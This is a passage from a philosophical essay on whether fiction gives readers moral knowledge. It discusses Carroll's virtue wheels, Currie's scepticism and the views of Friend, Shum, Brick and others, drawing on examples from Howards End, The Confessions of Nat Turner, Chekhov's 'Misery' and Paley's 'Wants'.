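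This result does not depend on how the plot turns out. Forster chose to have Leonard die, so the death is not evidence that imaginative people are dangerous to know. But Helen would have been careless with the Basts even if a kind stranger had paid their fare. An invented case can support the judgment that real kindness includes thinking about practical details such as train tickets, because that judgment is about what kindness is.

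### Do readers use the wheel?

Carroll cites the way people talk about novels and films as evidence that a structure critics find in a novel also plays a part in how ordinary people read it. People discuss the characters much as they discuss their acquaintances, asking who behaved badly, who was worse, and what somebody should have done.

*E.M. Forster's Howard's End* (2024), a reader's response on a personal website, is a fair example of such talk. The reader never loses sympathy for Margaret and never feels any for Henry, finds Tibby selfish and ineffectual, and follows Henry's flaws through to his failure to "connect" at the crucial moment. Unprompted by Carroll, the reader makes several of the comparisons in the table. The response also shows how a wheel can fail. The reader complains that Forster did not make Henry's virtues convincing, and cannot understand why Margaret would marry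 him. Someone who sees nothing good in Henry could learn from the novel that practicality is not enough, but could hardly learn that it is necessary.

Readers can also draw quite different lessons from the same cast of characters. *Antigone in Hertfordshire* (Yack 2020) uses *Howards End* to explain moral pluralism as a way of responding to moral conflicts. Yack contrasts this with the tragic view found in Sophocles' *Antigone*, and with pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin, who on Yack's account merely acknowledge that such conflicts are inevitable. This is not a strong objection to Carroll, since philosophers have argued for decades over what some famous thought experiments show, but it does mean that the wheel alone does not determine which concept a reader will think about.

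Readers' talk about characters is better evidence that they compare characters than that they learn from doing so. Football fans can compare strikers for hours without becoming better at football. Carroll can reply that fans do not use football skills to compare strikers, whereas readers who call Helen thoughtless use the same concept they would apply to a thoughtless friend. Some of the benefit therefore probably carries over, but only a study of readers' later judgments could show how much.

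### Are novels too elaborate?

Socrates describes his mad friend in a sentence or two and leaves out everything that might distract Cephalus. *Howards End* has over forty chapters, and a philosopher might object that with so much going on, nobody can tell which feature of a case produced the verdict. Henry, for example, lacks imagination, but he is also a hypocrite about sex. *The Third Man* has the same problem. Lime has betrayed Anna to the Russians and has hinted to Martins on a Ferris wheel that he could easily push him out, so a defender of Forster could say that by then Lime was no longer a friend.

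Philosophers also have reason to worry about the opposite fault, which is giving too little detail. Peter Winch complained in the late 1960s or soon after about his colleagues' fondness for trivial examples. O'Neill explains in *The Power of Example* that some of these examples dealt with minor perplexities, such as returning library books or annoying the neighbours with one's music, and that others only outlined a situation. A bare outline is easy to control, but it may leave out what a sensible person would want to know before judging. Virtues are particularly hard to judge from an outline, because a person shows them over time and in different circumstances. Readers could conclude little about Helen from one forgotten pair of train tickets if they had not followed her for twenty-odd chapters.

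A wheel of characters also restores some of the experimental control that detail takes away. If Henry were the only practical character, readers could not separate his lack of imagination from his hypocrisy, but Charles also lacks imagination, and his fault is not hypocrisy. The three Schlegels grew up in one household, so their upbringing explains little of the difference between them. These comparisons are much less controlled than a laboratory experiment, but philosophers' own cases are seldom better controlled. The objection is stronger against *The Third Man*, where the case against a principle rests on a single friendship.

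### Can examples guide action?

O'Neill, who writes in the Kantian tradition, argues against using fiction as a moral guide. On this view, an example has to be an example of something. A reader must know which principle Helen illustrates before she can serve as an example, and the principle then guides the reader. Thinking about examples may sharpen a pupil's judgment, but when it is unclear what to do, she cannot find out from an example.

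Part of this seems right. Suppose a reader has learned from *Howards End* that virtue requires both imagination and practicality, and her brother, who drinks, asks her for a loan. She now knows that she should try to understand what his life is like and think about where the money will go, but she does not yet know whether to lend it. Most philosophical thought experiments also leave such choices open, however. Cephalus learns that his definition of justice is wrong, and goes off to see to a sacrifice without a new rule for dealing with borrowed property. The three sceptical arguments were meant to show that fiction does not give knowledge, and knowledge of a concept is still knowledge when it leaves a choice open.

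The claim that the principle must come first is less convincing when the examples come in sets. Helen alone could illustrate generosity, impulsiveness or the folly of the rich. But Margaret shares most of her other qualities, so comparing the two draws attention to their difference in practicality, which readers may notice before they have any principle about it. They already need some moral concepts to notice anything amiss, but they do not need the principle that practicality is part of virtue.

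In *Narrative and Character Formation*, Cochrane suggests how fiction could affect conduct without supplying rules. Understanding someone's character requires picking out the episodes of their life that reveal traits or values and organising them into a story. Fiction lets readers practise this skill. It also gives them models of character that they can apply to real people, including themselves. A woman who recognises in herself the habit Helen has in *Howards End*, of starting rescues and leaving others to finish them, might see the next one through. Cochrane defends these benefits against worries raised by the philosophers Gregory Currie and Peter Goldie, but the benefits depend on real people resembling fictional characters. Some philosophers doubt that they do, because psychological experiments suggest that behaviour often depends more on the situation than on stable traits. If so, a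 reader may gain a clearer concept of practicality and still misjudge her friends by deciding from one bad day that they are like the Wilcoxes.

### Do the contrasts only unify the text?

Lamarque and Olsen accept that novelists contrast their characters, but they explain the contrasts as a way to hold a long text together and develop its theme. On their account, readers who notice that Helen and Henry have opposite faults are discovering how *Howards End* works as a novel, and this doesn't support any conclusion about virtue outside the novel.

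In *Literary Form and Ethical Content*, Lamarque develops this into a distinction between two levels of judgment. A reader may first judge that a character's act was cruel, then ask what the cruelty contributes to the work's design and whether it is gratuitous or fits in well. Lamarque considers these further questions aesthetic, not moral. He also distinguishes two ways of reading. People who read transparently look through the words at the characters and events, as if other words could have described the same events. People who read opaquely attend to the exact words, and for them the way a novelist presents a scene determines what the scene contains. He thinks only opaque reading treats a novel as literature.

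By this standard the virtue wheel belongs to transparent reading. A five-row table can convey much of it, and so could a film of the book. Lamarque would say that whatever readers learn from it, they do not learn it from the novel as a work of art. Carroll can largely accept this, because he wants to show that readers can gain moral knowledge from novels, and Lamarque says that most people read transparently and that there is no objection to this. Lamarque also allows that some readers could benefit morally, although he thinks the moral understanding they bring to a work matters more for appreciating it than any they take away.

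The two explanations are also compatible. A contrast between two witnesses may unify a lawyer's closing speech, and the jury may learn from it which witness to believe. One could even say that the contrast between Helen and Henry unifies *Howards End* only because readers see that both fall short of the same ideal, and readers have to think about the ideal to see this.

This leaves the question of why anyone should read the novel if a table will do. Someone who reads only the table has to take it on trust that Helen is impractical and Henry is blind. A reader of the novel judges these things for herself, sometimes against the narrator's promptings, and her judgments are the premises she has to supply for Carroll's argument to work. The novel's exact wording can also affect those judgments, so a careful opaque reader may get more moral benefit from the book than Lamarque sets out to show.

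### Ethical value and moral value

McGregor (2017), in *The Ethical Value of Narrative Representation*, distinguishes a story's ethical value (being moral as opposed to amoral) from its moral value (being moral as opposed to immoral). He argues that narratives necessarily have ethical value but not necessarily moral value, and that philosophers and literary critics have confused the two. He defends this deflationary view against Martha Nussbaum's theory of realist novels, Carroll's virtue wheels, and the literary theorist Geoffrey Galt Harpham's idea that a story's closure imposes a moral order.

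The distinction could count against virtue wheels. A novel could have the cast of *Howards End* and the opposite sympathies. It would present Charles as the hero, a man of action surrounded by people who think too much. Henry would be nearly as good but gone soft, Margaret would waste her abilities on strangers, and Helen would deserve her ruin. The characters would vary as systematically as Forster's do and give readers as much to compare. This wheel would be ethical in McGregor's sense, because it deals with good and bad character, but readers would learn from it to admire Charles, who is a bully.

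Carroll need not claim that every wheel has moral value, since his third premise is only about some works. Philosophers can construct misleading thought experiments too, but nobody concludes that thought experiments are worthless. However, McGregor's point does limit what the wheel can explain. Forster's version and the inverted one have the same structure, so the structure cannot be what makes one of them a source of moral knowledge. The difference is whether the verdicts readers supply are correct, which was also the difficulty with *The Birth of a Nation*.

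## Fiction as a source of new moral beliefs

In *The Confessions of Nat Turner*, Nat's owner Samuel Turner encourages him to read, gives him a trade and promises to free him. When the estate fails, Samuel hands Nat over to a clergyman who is supposed to keep the promise but sells him instead. Nat loses more than he would have if he had never hoped for freedom. An episode like this might persuade a reader that a slaveholder's kindness can be cruel.

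If this belief is new to her, it counts as knowledge only if something warrants it. That could be Styron's testimony, what she finds when she tests the claim herself, or the reasoning she follows in the novel.

### The author as informant

People learn much of what they know by being told it, and Peter Kivy argued late in his career that novelists can tell us things too. One of his examples, according to Holliday's review of *Once upon a Time*, is the chapter on whales in *Moby-Dick*. Melville wanted to state facts about whales, and imparting knowledge has always been one aim of literature. Kivy counted authors, along with journalists, historians and physicians, among those Western society certifies as reliable truth-tellers, other things being equal. Their reliability would then warrant a reader's belief, much as a newspaper's does.

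Holliday is unconvinced, because even historical novelists can plead artistic licence when someone catches them in an error, and most people do not consider novelists as authoritative as historians. Kivy himself retreated to speaking of "putative" knowledge, a notion Holliday finds poorly defined.

Friend (2023), in *Fiction, Belief and Understanding*, argues that readers assume a story's world resembles the real one unless they have reason to think otherwise, and that they likewise believe new information from the story unless they have reason not to. Readers of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, for instance, accept that many people who escaped slavery ended up in Cincinnati, but do not start believing in ghosts. If readers are justified in treating a work as accurate on some subject, Friend argues, they are justified by default in the beliefs they form about that subject from the work. They lose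 this justification if they have reason to distrust the author, as readers of Michael Crichton's *State of Fear* do on climate science.

Friend is mainly concerned with facts, but new facts often lead to new moral beliefs. People who find out how battery hens live sometimes change their minds about eating eggs. A reader of Styron's novel might learn that no court would make an owner keep a promise to free a slave. If she already thought it cruel to raise hopes without guaranteeing them, she can conclude that making such a promise was cruel. Her conclusion is new, and her warrant for it depends partly on Styron's reliability about the law of slavery.

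It is harder to take the moral claim itself on an author's word. In *Partial Evidence*, Shum (2017) holds that a witness's credibility depends on sincerity, competence, coherence and a record of being right. A novel's "implied author", the personality readers construct from the text, has no life outside the text that could confirm these qualities. But an implied author can be coherent, and over several books can build a record of moral judgments that readers found worth taking seriously. Shum thinks this earns some trust, though never enough on its own. He compares weak evidence to an old pair of glasses. Someone who needs a prescription of −5 but has only a −2 pair should wear them, but should not trust what she sees as much as she would with the right pair.

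Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn is a better informant than most novelists. Friend describes *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* as compressing his own and other prisoners' experience of the Soviet camps into a single day. The hero takes pride in laying a straight wall for his jailers. A reader who would have called this servile may come to believe that doing forced work well can be a way to keep one's self-respect. She has some reason to take Solzhenitsyn's word for it because he had laid bricks in a camp, whereas Styron had no comparable authority about being enslaved.

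Harold raises a difficulty about Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* that applies here too. Readers trust Sinclair on the meatpacking industry because they know from outside the novel that he researched it. This difficulty seems tolerable, since people don't learn from a newspaper alone whether to trust it. A more important limit is that someone who takes Solzhenitsyn's word about self-respect may still not understand why he is right, for the reasons Hills gives about moral testimony in general.

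### Stories as hypotheses

Kivy's earlier proposal, that readers test a novel's claims as hypotheses, does not require them to trust the author. Their warrant comes from their own experience and from what other people tell them. Harold explains that Kivy, in the 1997 chapter "The Laboratory of Fictional Truth", counts this testing as part of the proper experience of literature, even on days when the reader is partway through the book but not reading it. Kivy also resisted the complaint that literary claims are too banal to matter, in *On the Banality of Literary Truths* (1997).

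Styron's reader can test the claim against real testimony, such as Harriet Jacobs's autobiography of 1861. Jacobs recalls a kind mistress who taught her to read. Jacobs expected the mistress to free her, but the mistress's will left her to a five-year-old niece. The reader might also remember a manager whose favours to a colleague on an insecure contract made it impossible for the colleague to complain. If former slaves had generally written that a gentle owner simply made their lives better, she would have had to narrow the claim or drop it. As it is, she has good evidence for it, so it no longer matters that Styron invented the scenes that suggested it.

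If all the evidence comes from elsewhere, one might ask what the novel contributed. Vidmar, in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, discusses this objection to the philosopher David Novitz, who also thought that readers test a story's claims against the world. Kivy responds by stretching the definition of reading to include the tests, which seems to settle the matter by stipulation. Shum's better answer is that fiction is especially good at moral suggestion and can suggest views that a reader would otherwise never have come across. We can credit the novel for this, just as we credit a doctor who thinks of the right diagnosis even though a laboratory confirms it.

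The philosopher David Davies, whom Vidmar also discusses, thinks that readers do much of the testing as they read. To follow a story, they build a mental model of it using knowledge of the world that they may never have put into words. This knowledge can also make the story's general claims feel true or false. Davies says that such learning requires "reliability in the reader", not in the author. But some readers are more reliable than others. Someone who grew up on tales of contented slaves might have felt in 1967 that Styron's claim was false, and would have trusted that feeling.

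It is also doubtful that most readers test the claims they find in fiction. Harold cites the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who concluded that people tend to believe what they read in fiction unless something prompts them to scrutinise it. Even readers who resist a claim may become more alert to evidence for it, because they have practised imagining that it is true. So Styron's reader may remember the manipulative manager and forget three others who were simply kind. She could still conclude that kindness *can* be cruel, since one good example establishes that, but forgetting the others would ruin her case for thinking that kindness under slavery was usually cruel.

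### Stories that support their own thesis

In a 2011 essay on Billy Wilder's film *Sunset Boulevard*, Carroll again treats a story as an argument that its audience completes. He calls such arguments maieutic because they draw out what the audience already implicitly knows. Harold explains that the evidence consists of memories and intuitions that the story brings to mind and arranges to support a conclusion.

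In *Sunset Boulevard*, Norma Desmond, a forgotten star of silent films, plans a comeback as Salome. Joe Gillis, the young screenwriter she keeps, finally tells her that there is nothing tragic about being fifty unless she tries to be twenty-five, and she shoots him. A viewer who had thought of ageing as simply a misfortune might remember an aunt who dressed like her daughters and was miserable, and a neighbour who happily took up the cello at sixty. Norma's story is invented, so it can't prove anything about ageing, but the viewer's memories of real people can support a new belief. She had known about the aunt and the neighbour for years, and the film led her to draw a conclusion from what she already knew.

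Clarificationists might count this viewer as an example of clarification. In his essay *Cracks in the glass*, Gregory Currie argues that this would help them little, because a person who infers a third belief from two others has acquired a belief. He therefore regards Clarificationism as one version of the view that fiction provides new knowledge.

One problem with this kind of support is that viewers may disagree about what the thesis is. Harold's example is *The Turn of the Screw*, which some critics read as being about courage in facing ghosts and others as being about sexual repression and madness. Someone could likewise watch *Sunset Boulevard* and blame the studios, which made Norma famous as a girl and dropped her when sound films arrived. This viewer would remember different people, perhaps a colleague whose firm pushed him out at fifty-five, and would conclude that Gillis was being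 glib.

The film-maker also chooses which memories to call up, much as a barrister can get a misleading story out of an honest witness by asking only some of the questions. Another film, about a joyful comeback at fifty, might have reminded the same viewer of people who were right not to act their age. She has real reasons for her conclusion, but the film-maker selected them. To know whether the conclusion is true, she has to look for cases that the film did not bring to mind, which is roughly what Kivy recommends.

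### Currie's case against

Currie's *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) is the fullest recent attack on the idea that people learn from fiction, though it is less sweeping than its reputation suggests. Introducing the book in a *Book Symposium*, Currie grants that fiction can give people reasonable beliefs and sometimes knowledge. He objects that philosophers have made ambitious claims about learning from fiction without looking for evidence, and that they would have had trouble finding it.

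Part of the case is Currie's view that the practices of literature do little to secure truth. A historian who invents a document risks her career, whereas a novelist who is wrong about jealousy risks very little. Currie remarks, in a passage Lamarque quotes in a review of *Imagining and Knowing*, that critics who make "quite startling claims" about an author's psychological truthfulness hardly ever argue for them. And few people state an author's views on love precisely enough to refute them. Lamarque agrees with much of this, and notes that Currie admits truth contributes to literary value.

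*Cracks in the glass* compares fiction to a cartoon used to teach skiing. An instructor could show a slowed-down film of a champion or draw a cartoon of one. The cartoon may show every movement clearly, but it shows only what the instructor believes about skiing, so even a beautifully drawn one could teach bad technique. Currie suspects that novelists like Henry James are in the position of the instructor who draws the cartoon. In *The Golden Bowl*, Adam Verver pictures his daughter as a sea creature floating in a warm summer sea, and the image helps him to let her go. Martha Nussbaum treats the image as a moral achievement in itself. Currie sees no reason to think that picturing people like this helps anyone treat them well. He suggests that readers don't ask whether it does because the passage is so moving, and he calls this an illusion of insight.

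Currie also has a psychological explanation of why readers accept such things. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read an account of a crime and recommended a sentence. The account included false details that made the crime seem worse, printed in red so that readers could tell they were false. People who had to search for digits while reading still recommended longer sentences. Currie infers, following Dan Sperber, that keeping falsehoods out of our beliefs takes effort, which we make mainly when something is at stake for us. Novels seldom seem to affect our interests, and a difficult style may use up the attention we have left. This explanation is plausible but partly conjecture, since Gilbert's subjects were not reading novels and Currie admits that he has no systematic evidence that beautiful writing makes people believe what it describes.

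The evidence of benefits is also thin. Some psychologists reported that reading one short story increased people's empathy, but others have struggled to repeat the result. Schellekens, in the same *Book Symposium*, replies that readers gain from a lifetime of books, so asking what someone learned from *Anna Karenina* is like asking what she learned in 1998. Currie answers that slow effects can still be measured, just as researchers know something about the effects of smoking one to four cigarettes a day even though nobody can detect the harm of a single one. He is right that the defenders should look for such effects. However, empathy is not moral knowledge, and failing to find an increase in empathy is little evidence about whether Styron's readers came away with a true belief.

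Currie suggests that readers may only be pretending to learn, as an extension of pretending that the characters exist. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, in another review of *Imagining and Knowing*, objects that learning something within a pretence does not make the learning pretended. Gilmore (2022), in *Commentary on Fiction*, gives the example of engineers who learn about the stresses on a real aeroplane from a model in a wind tunnel. Gilmore also points out that the suggestion weakens Currie's other worries. If readers only pretend to learn from fiction, then perhaps they only pretend to pick up its errors, and lowered vigilance would do them no harm.

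These arguments are strongest against the kind of warrant that rests on trusting authors. Gilmore adds that occasional truths do not make a source reliable, and that a person who wrongly believes a medicine works is worse off than one who has no idea. Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, replies that audiences, critics and rival storytellers do test fiction, as when David Sloan Wilson wrote *Atlas Hugged* to challenge Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. But an admirer of Rand can read both books and keep her opinions, so such competition does not show who is right. Kivy's careful reader is in a stronger position because she looks for evidence outside the novel, and Currie can object only that few readers do this.

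He also mainly criticises the idea that novelists have insight into the finest details of moral thinking. He accepts that simpler stories about slavery or persecution can make people recognise how others suffer. Styron's claim about kindness seems to fall between these two cases.

### A defence of carrying beliefs into life

Vidmar Jovanović answered Currie in 2025 by defending "transmission", in which readers apply beliefs from a story to the real world. Readers can instead quarantine a belief, holding it only about the story. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez, who draws this distinction, thinks *The Birth of a Nation* invites its audience to apply its racist attitudes to real people, whereas the unethical attitudes in Quentin Tarantino's *Django Unchained* are confined to the film.

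Vidmar Jovanović argues that as readers gain experience of books and authors, they get better at deciding what to quarantine, or keep out of their beliefs about the real world. Some authors deserve trust, such as Michel Houellebecq, who has a degree in agriculture and researches his subjects extensively. Other sources make mistakes too, and someone with no scientific training may be better at judging a novelist's reliability than at judging conflicting reports on diet and the environment. What readers take from fiction into their beliefs also depends on their curiosity, concerns and taste. This would explain the experiments' disappointing results, since a test of one story on a mixed group will miss effects that occur only in readers who care about its subject.

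Her leading example is Houellebecq's *Serotonin*. She says a reader who thinks giving up meat is simply admirable may learn from the novel that it leaves farmers penniless. The example is awkward because the dairy farmers in the novel suffer mainly from cheap imports and the end of European milk quotas. A reader who blamed vegans for their ruin would hold a belief that the novel does little to support. That reader might still learn to ask who is harmed by other people's moral choices, which is a good question regardless of what ruined these farmers.

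Vidmar Jovanović calls her cognitivism "slightly impoverished" compared with what others have wanted, and accepts that false beliefs pass from stories to readers in the same way as true ones. *Gone with the Wind*, for example, may persuade people that slaves had a good life before the Civil War. She replies that we can still learn from the novel how such a view became so common, but only readers who have already rejected the view can learn this. Her comparison with science is also weaker than it looks, because scientists have the job of finding each other's mistakes, and Currie says literature lacks this.

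Her defence therefore makes it plausible that a careful reader who chooses an author well sometimes gains knowledge from fiction, but it does not show that people who take beliefs from fiction usually do. Acquisition accounts need only the weaker claim, because they concern what some works can do for some readers.

### Do moral claims need evidence?

Currie asks for the kind of evidence that would support a claim in psychology. Whether that demand is fair depends on what the reader has come to believe, and Styron's claim about kindness has three parts. The first is the historical claim that owners made promises like Samuel Turner's and broke them. The second is the psychological claim that losing a hope hurts more than never having had it. The third is the moral claim that giving someone hope while keeping the power to take it away wrongs that person, even if the intention is good.

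An invented story can't establish the historical part, which historians need documents for, or the psychological part, which psychologists would want to test by studying real people. The moral part is different because, as Shum argues, moral values apply to possible situations as well as actual ones. If the novel's Samuel Turner was cruel to treat Nat as he did, any real owner who did the same in exactly the same position would be cruel too. Jacobs's autobiography shows that such things happened, but readers can judge that they would be wrong without it.

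This answers much of Currie's case, but the reader's warrant for the moral part is now her own judgment about an imagined case. Carroll appeals to the same warrant in his argument about thought experiments. Defenders of acquisition accounts who stop relying on authors and on history to escape Currie's case therefore end up with a view close to Clarificationism, though they can still say that the reader's conclusion is new.

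Most moral claims that matter in practice are mixed in this way. Shum gives the example of William, who thinks the state should leave homeless people to local charity and tests this view by imagining himself sleeping rough in northern England. He first has to find out how cold the nights are and how often people there help. A novel about a homeless man could guide William's imagination, but if it portrayed the nights as milder or the neighbours as more generous than they really are, William would reach the wrong verdict even if his moral reasoning was good.

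A reader's judgment might also be bad to begin with. Shum discusses Peter Singer's view that moral theorists should ignore people's intuitions about cases because they often come from prejudice, religious indoctrination or self-interest. Shum would keep these intuitions as partial evidence, for a reader to weigh against her other judgments and experiences. But he warns that vivid writing contains evaluations that often affect readers before they notice. Styron's reader may not need historical records to judge Samuel Turner, but she should ask whether she would judge him the same way if a less gifted writer had described his actions.

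Harold shows that other theories of morality would again change what evidence is needed. Particularists deny that there are true general principles such as "all acts of cruelty are wrong". If they are right, Styron's reader can learn only that these acts of kindness, within this institution, were cruel. She could not infer anything from this about Jacobs's mistress, and would have to consider that case separately.

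Fictionalists think that "torture is wrong" is like "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" in that neither is literally true, but certain shared stories make each the right thing to say. If so, moral lessons would have no gap to cross between fiction and life, which Harold thinks cognitivists may find attractive. But the lessons of *The Birth of a Nation* could carry over into life just as easily, so a fictionalist would still have to explain why some of our moral stories are better than others.

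## Fiction as a source of new experience, ways of seeing and concepts

A reader might finish *The Confessions of Nat Turner* with no new belief she could state, yet think she has some idea of what it was like to wait for a freedom that never came. Many defenders of fiction care more about this kind of gain, or about new ways of seeing and new concepts, than about new beliefs. They have to explain how an invented story produces the gain, and how much of it the reader already had.

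### What a life is like

The philosopher Hilary Putnam describes a climber who stops halfway up a mountain because he is unsure how to go on. He imagines taking one route and getting into a difficulty he cannot imagine a way out of. He then imagines reaching the top without trouble by another route, and takes that one. According to *The Two-Fold Cognitive Value of Fiction’s Imaginative Aspect*, people do something similar when they wonder whether to change careers or leave a lover. They imagine living with each choice and notice how they feel about it. A novelist can help them by describing predicaments they would not have thought of.

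The same essay distinguishes three ways of imagining Emma Bovary sitting in her room in a loose dressing gown. A reader can simply suppose that she is there. He can picture her from across the room, perhaps in a blue gown, though Flaubert does not mention the colour. Or he can imagine being Emma, stuck in the provinces with a husband she does not love. Only the last gives him an idea of what her life is like, and without it he will hardly see her as a tragic heroine.

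In 1998, long before he became a sceptic about learning from fiction, Gregory Currie gave two reasons why such exercises might teach people more than daydreaming does. Readers are not in the middle of a crisis, so they have attention to spare for their own reactions. Good novelists also think up more complex and instructive situations than most people could, and their comments guide the reader's reflection. Currie thought the results could help people plan. Harold illustrates this with *The Jungle*: anyone who learned from it what meatpacking work was like would conclude that the industry needed reform. Matthew Kieran made a related case in 1996.

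Imagining a life can also change what a reader values. The narrator of Marilynne Robinson's *Gilead* is an old minister who has spent nearly all his life in one small Iowa town, although his brother and father both urged him to leave. A reader who thinks staying put shows a lack of courage may understand by the end of the novel why someone would choose it. Even if she doesn't conclude that he was right, she now knows something about the attractions of such a life and could consider them when making her own plans.

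The main worry is whether what readers imagine is accurate. Putnam's climber will soon discover whether he imagined the route correctly, but Styron's white readers had no such test. Harold warns that people who wrongly think they know what another life is like may support harmful policies as a result. Readers can sometimes check what they imagined, as when a person who has read about widowhood talks to widows or later loses her own husband. Nobody can now talk to a person enslaved in Virginia in 1831, although written testimony survives.

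Errors about a character's circumstances are easier to find. Friend argues that how people learn facts from fiction is essential to explaining several of fiction's other benefits, and knowledge of what a life is like seems to be a good example. A reader who thought that Nat could take his owner to court would imagine the wrong kind of hope. Correcting this mistake would rule out one wrong idea of how Nat felt, though she still would not know exactly how he felt.

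Taking up another person's point of view in a novel may do some good even if the reader gets it wrong. Psaila (2024) distinguishes two benefits of doing so: finding out what certain experiences are like and becoming more aware of other people. A reader might badly misjudge how Nat's disappointment felt but still become more aware that a man the law treated as property had hopes of his own.

To imagine any of this, readers have to draw on their own experiences. Somebody who has never waited anxiously for anything will get little from Nat's story, and somebody whose only anxious wait was for a promotion may imagine slavery as a very bad version of that. Carroll could therefore say that readers rearrange feelings they already have. This seems right, but they may still learn something new. A reader who has felt both gratitude and fear may not know, until she imagines it, what it would be like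 to feel both towards the same man every day for years.

### Showing as opposed to telling

The philosopher Paul Grice compared two ways of informing a man that somebody has been too familiar with his wife. One could hand him a photograph of the two together or a drawing of the same scene. The photograph gives him a reason to believe this happened even if he doesn't trust the person who hands it over, but the drawing gives him hardly any reason unless he trusts whoever drew it.

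In *Show, Don't Tell*, Brick (2023) uses Grice's ideas to distinguish showing from telling. Someone who tells you something relies on your ability to recognise a trustworthy informant, while someone who shows you something presents a consideration that is itself a reason to believe it. A novel seems more like a drawing of an affair than a photograph of one, and it would be no better than the drawing as evidence about a particular marriage. But Brick thinks that authors can show readers moral facts, and that these facts hold outside the story as well as inside it.

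In Chekhov's story "Misery", Iona, a cab driver in St Petersburg, has just lost his son. He tries to tell his passengers about it, but an officer closes his eyes and some young men jeer at him and tell him to hurry up. In the end he tells his horse. Most readers feel pity for Iona and some anger at the passengers. On Brick's account, such emotions acquaint readers with moral properties of the situation, here the passengers' callousness, so readers do not have to take Chekhov's word for it, just as they would not if they were sitting in the cab.

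A counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if something else were, connects the story to the world. Real passengers who treated a grieving driver the way the story's passengers do would be callous, just as a real owner who behaved like Samuel Turner would be cruel.

Brick thinks readers also gain moral understanding this way. She treats such understanding as a skill of responding to morally relevant features. A reader of "Misery" has felt why it matters that somebody listens, so she may respond better to a colleague who keeps bringing up his late wife in meetings than if she had only been told to be kind to the bereaved.

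Many philosophers have doubted that it is rational to pity someone who does not exist, and Brick defends such emotions against this doubt. A greater problem is that emotions about fiction can be mistaken in other ways. A film-maker can use music and a handsome actor to make an audience feel tenderly towards a swindler, which would mislead them about how he behaves.

A true counterfactual can also mislead people who are wrong about when it applies. The villains of *The Birth of a Nation* menace white women, and it is true that real men who did so would be dangerous. The film's lie is that black men in the South generally behaved this way, and viewers could not tell from their own fear whether they did.

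On Brick's account, readers must also already be capable of the right emotions. A reader who is bored by Iona and amused by the young men learns nothing from Chekhov's story. Carroll would count the readiness to pity a grieving father as part of the moral stock readers already have, and would say that the story exercises it. Brick can agree that readers bring this readiness to the story and still maintain that what they learn by using it is new, just as a person with good eyesight can see new things.

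### Ways of seeing

Putnam also discussed Louis-Ferdinand Céline's *Journey to the End of the Night*, a novel with a very bleak view of human beings. He said that it taught him how the world looks to someone who is sure that love does not exist, without teaching him that this is true. He called this knowledge of a possibility and counted it as conceptual knowledge.

James O. Young thinks that works of art offer perspectives on their subjects, and that people test a perspective by adopting it and seeing whether they understand the subject better. Suppose one of Céline's readers spends a week looking at her own office as he would, expecting people to be selfish. She may better understand the fight over a promotion, because she had been reluctant to believe that her friends could be so selfish. But she will find it hard to explain why the accountant drives a sick neighbour to hospital every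 Thursday. She can keep the part of Céline's perspective that helped her understand the office.

Readers sometimes adopt a way of seeing without testing it or even noticing it. Walker (2021), in *Art's Underthought*, challenges Carroll's assumption that people fill the gaps in a story only with attitudes they already hold. Walker starts from David Lewis's point about conversation. If I say "Even Joe Biden will do a better job", I take for granted that Biden will not be especially good, and unless somebody objects, we will carry on as if we all agreed. A film's audience can't object, so they can only go along with what the film-makers take for granted or lose some of their involvement in the story.

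Walker's example is *The Devil Wears Prada*. Andrea's boyfriend leaves her because she always puts her demanding job first, and she later gives up the job and tells him he was right about everything. Walker thinks viewers must accept that a woman deserves blame for choosing her career over her family life to engage fully with the story. Someone who had never thought so might leave the cinema with this attitude. Walker adds that people are especially likely to keep moral attitudes from a story, since they tend to think moral truths hold in every possible world, including fictional ones.

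Walker's example is a good objection to Carroll's claim that stories only activate what audiences bring. It does not yet support the view that stories provide new knowledge, because the attitude is a bad one and viewers absorb it without any reason. A film-maker could pass on a good attitude in the same way, but viewers would then be better off only by luck, unless they later thought about it.

Other philosophers think that readers of fiction gain an ability to attend more closely to what is in front of them. Martha Nussbaum thinks that careful reading trains people to notice particulars, and that the rightness of an action can depend on details that only artistic language can capture. For example, if there is a kind way to tell a friend that her novel is no good, it will depend on how much she hopes for from it and what she said about it last week. In a passage that Harold quotes, Cora Diamond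 describes a kind of attention to the world that involves "the exercise of all our faculties".

Bailin (2009), in *Aesthetic Criticism, Interpretation, and the Creation of Ideals*, infers from Nussbaum's view that if fine perception is what matters, a skilful novelist who portrays a villain's reasons in detail may do readers more moral good than a well-meaning one who relies on stereotypes.

It is less clear that fiction is necessary. Plumer (2020), in *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, thinks that literary cognitivists should show that the knowledge depends crucially on the work being fictional, and questions whether views like Nussbaum's meet this standard. A well-written memoir might train the same attention. But Henry James can tell us exactly what each of two characters hopes the other has not noticed, whereas a memoirist can describe only what she knows.

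Carroll could accept most of this. A reader who learns to notice that a friend is hoping for too much applies a concept of hope that she already had, and Carroll says something similar about readers who learn to see through Steerforth. Philosophers who think that readers acquire concepts from fiction pose a more serious challenge to him.

### John on "Wants"

Grace Paley's "Wants", which first appeared in the early 1970s, is only a few pages long. *A Summary and Analysis of ‘Wants’ by Grace Paley* (Tearle, 2025) describes how the narrator meets her former husband at the library, where she is returning two books eighteen years overdue. He follows her in and blames her for the failure of their twenty-seven-year marriage. He says that he always wanted a sailboat but she never wanted anything, and that it is too late for her now because she will "always want nothing". After he leaves, she thinks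 of things she does want. She wants to be a different person, one who returns library books on time. She had promised her children to end the war. She also wishes she had stayed married to one man all her life, though she can't say which of her two husbands it should have been.

Eileen John used this story in a 1998 article to explain how readers gain conceptual knowledge. According to *The Two-Fold Cognitive Value of Fiction's Imaginative Aspect*, she finds the husband's complaint strange because people often criticise each other for wanting too much, but it is unclear what could be wrong with wanting nothing. Readers cannot decide what to think of the narrator until they have considered this, so they examine the concept of desire in the course of ordinary reading, without having to be philosophers or put the story to some extra use.

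A reader can take the examination further than the husband does. He seems to think that wanting something means having a definite object in view and pursuing it, as he is pursuing his boat. By that standard, the narrator's wish to be a different person hardly counts as wanting, since for eighteen years she has done nothing about it except keep the books. A reader who thinks she does want to be different has to give up the idea that wanting requires pursuit. That reader may then notice, as Tearle does, that "to want" also means "to lack". Perhaps the husband resents that his wife never seemed to lack anything, and so never seemed to need what he provided.

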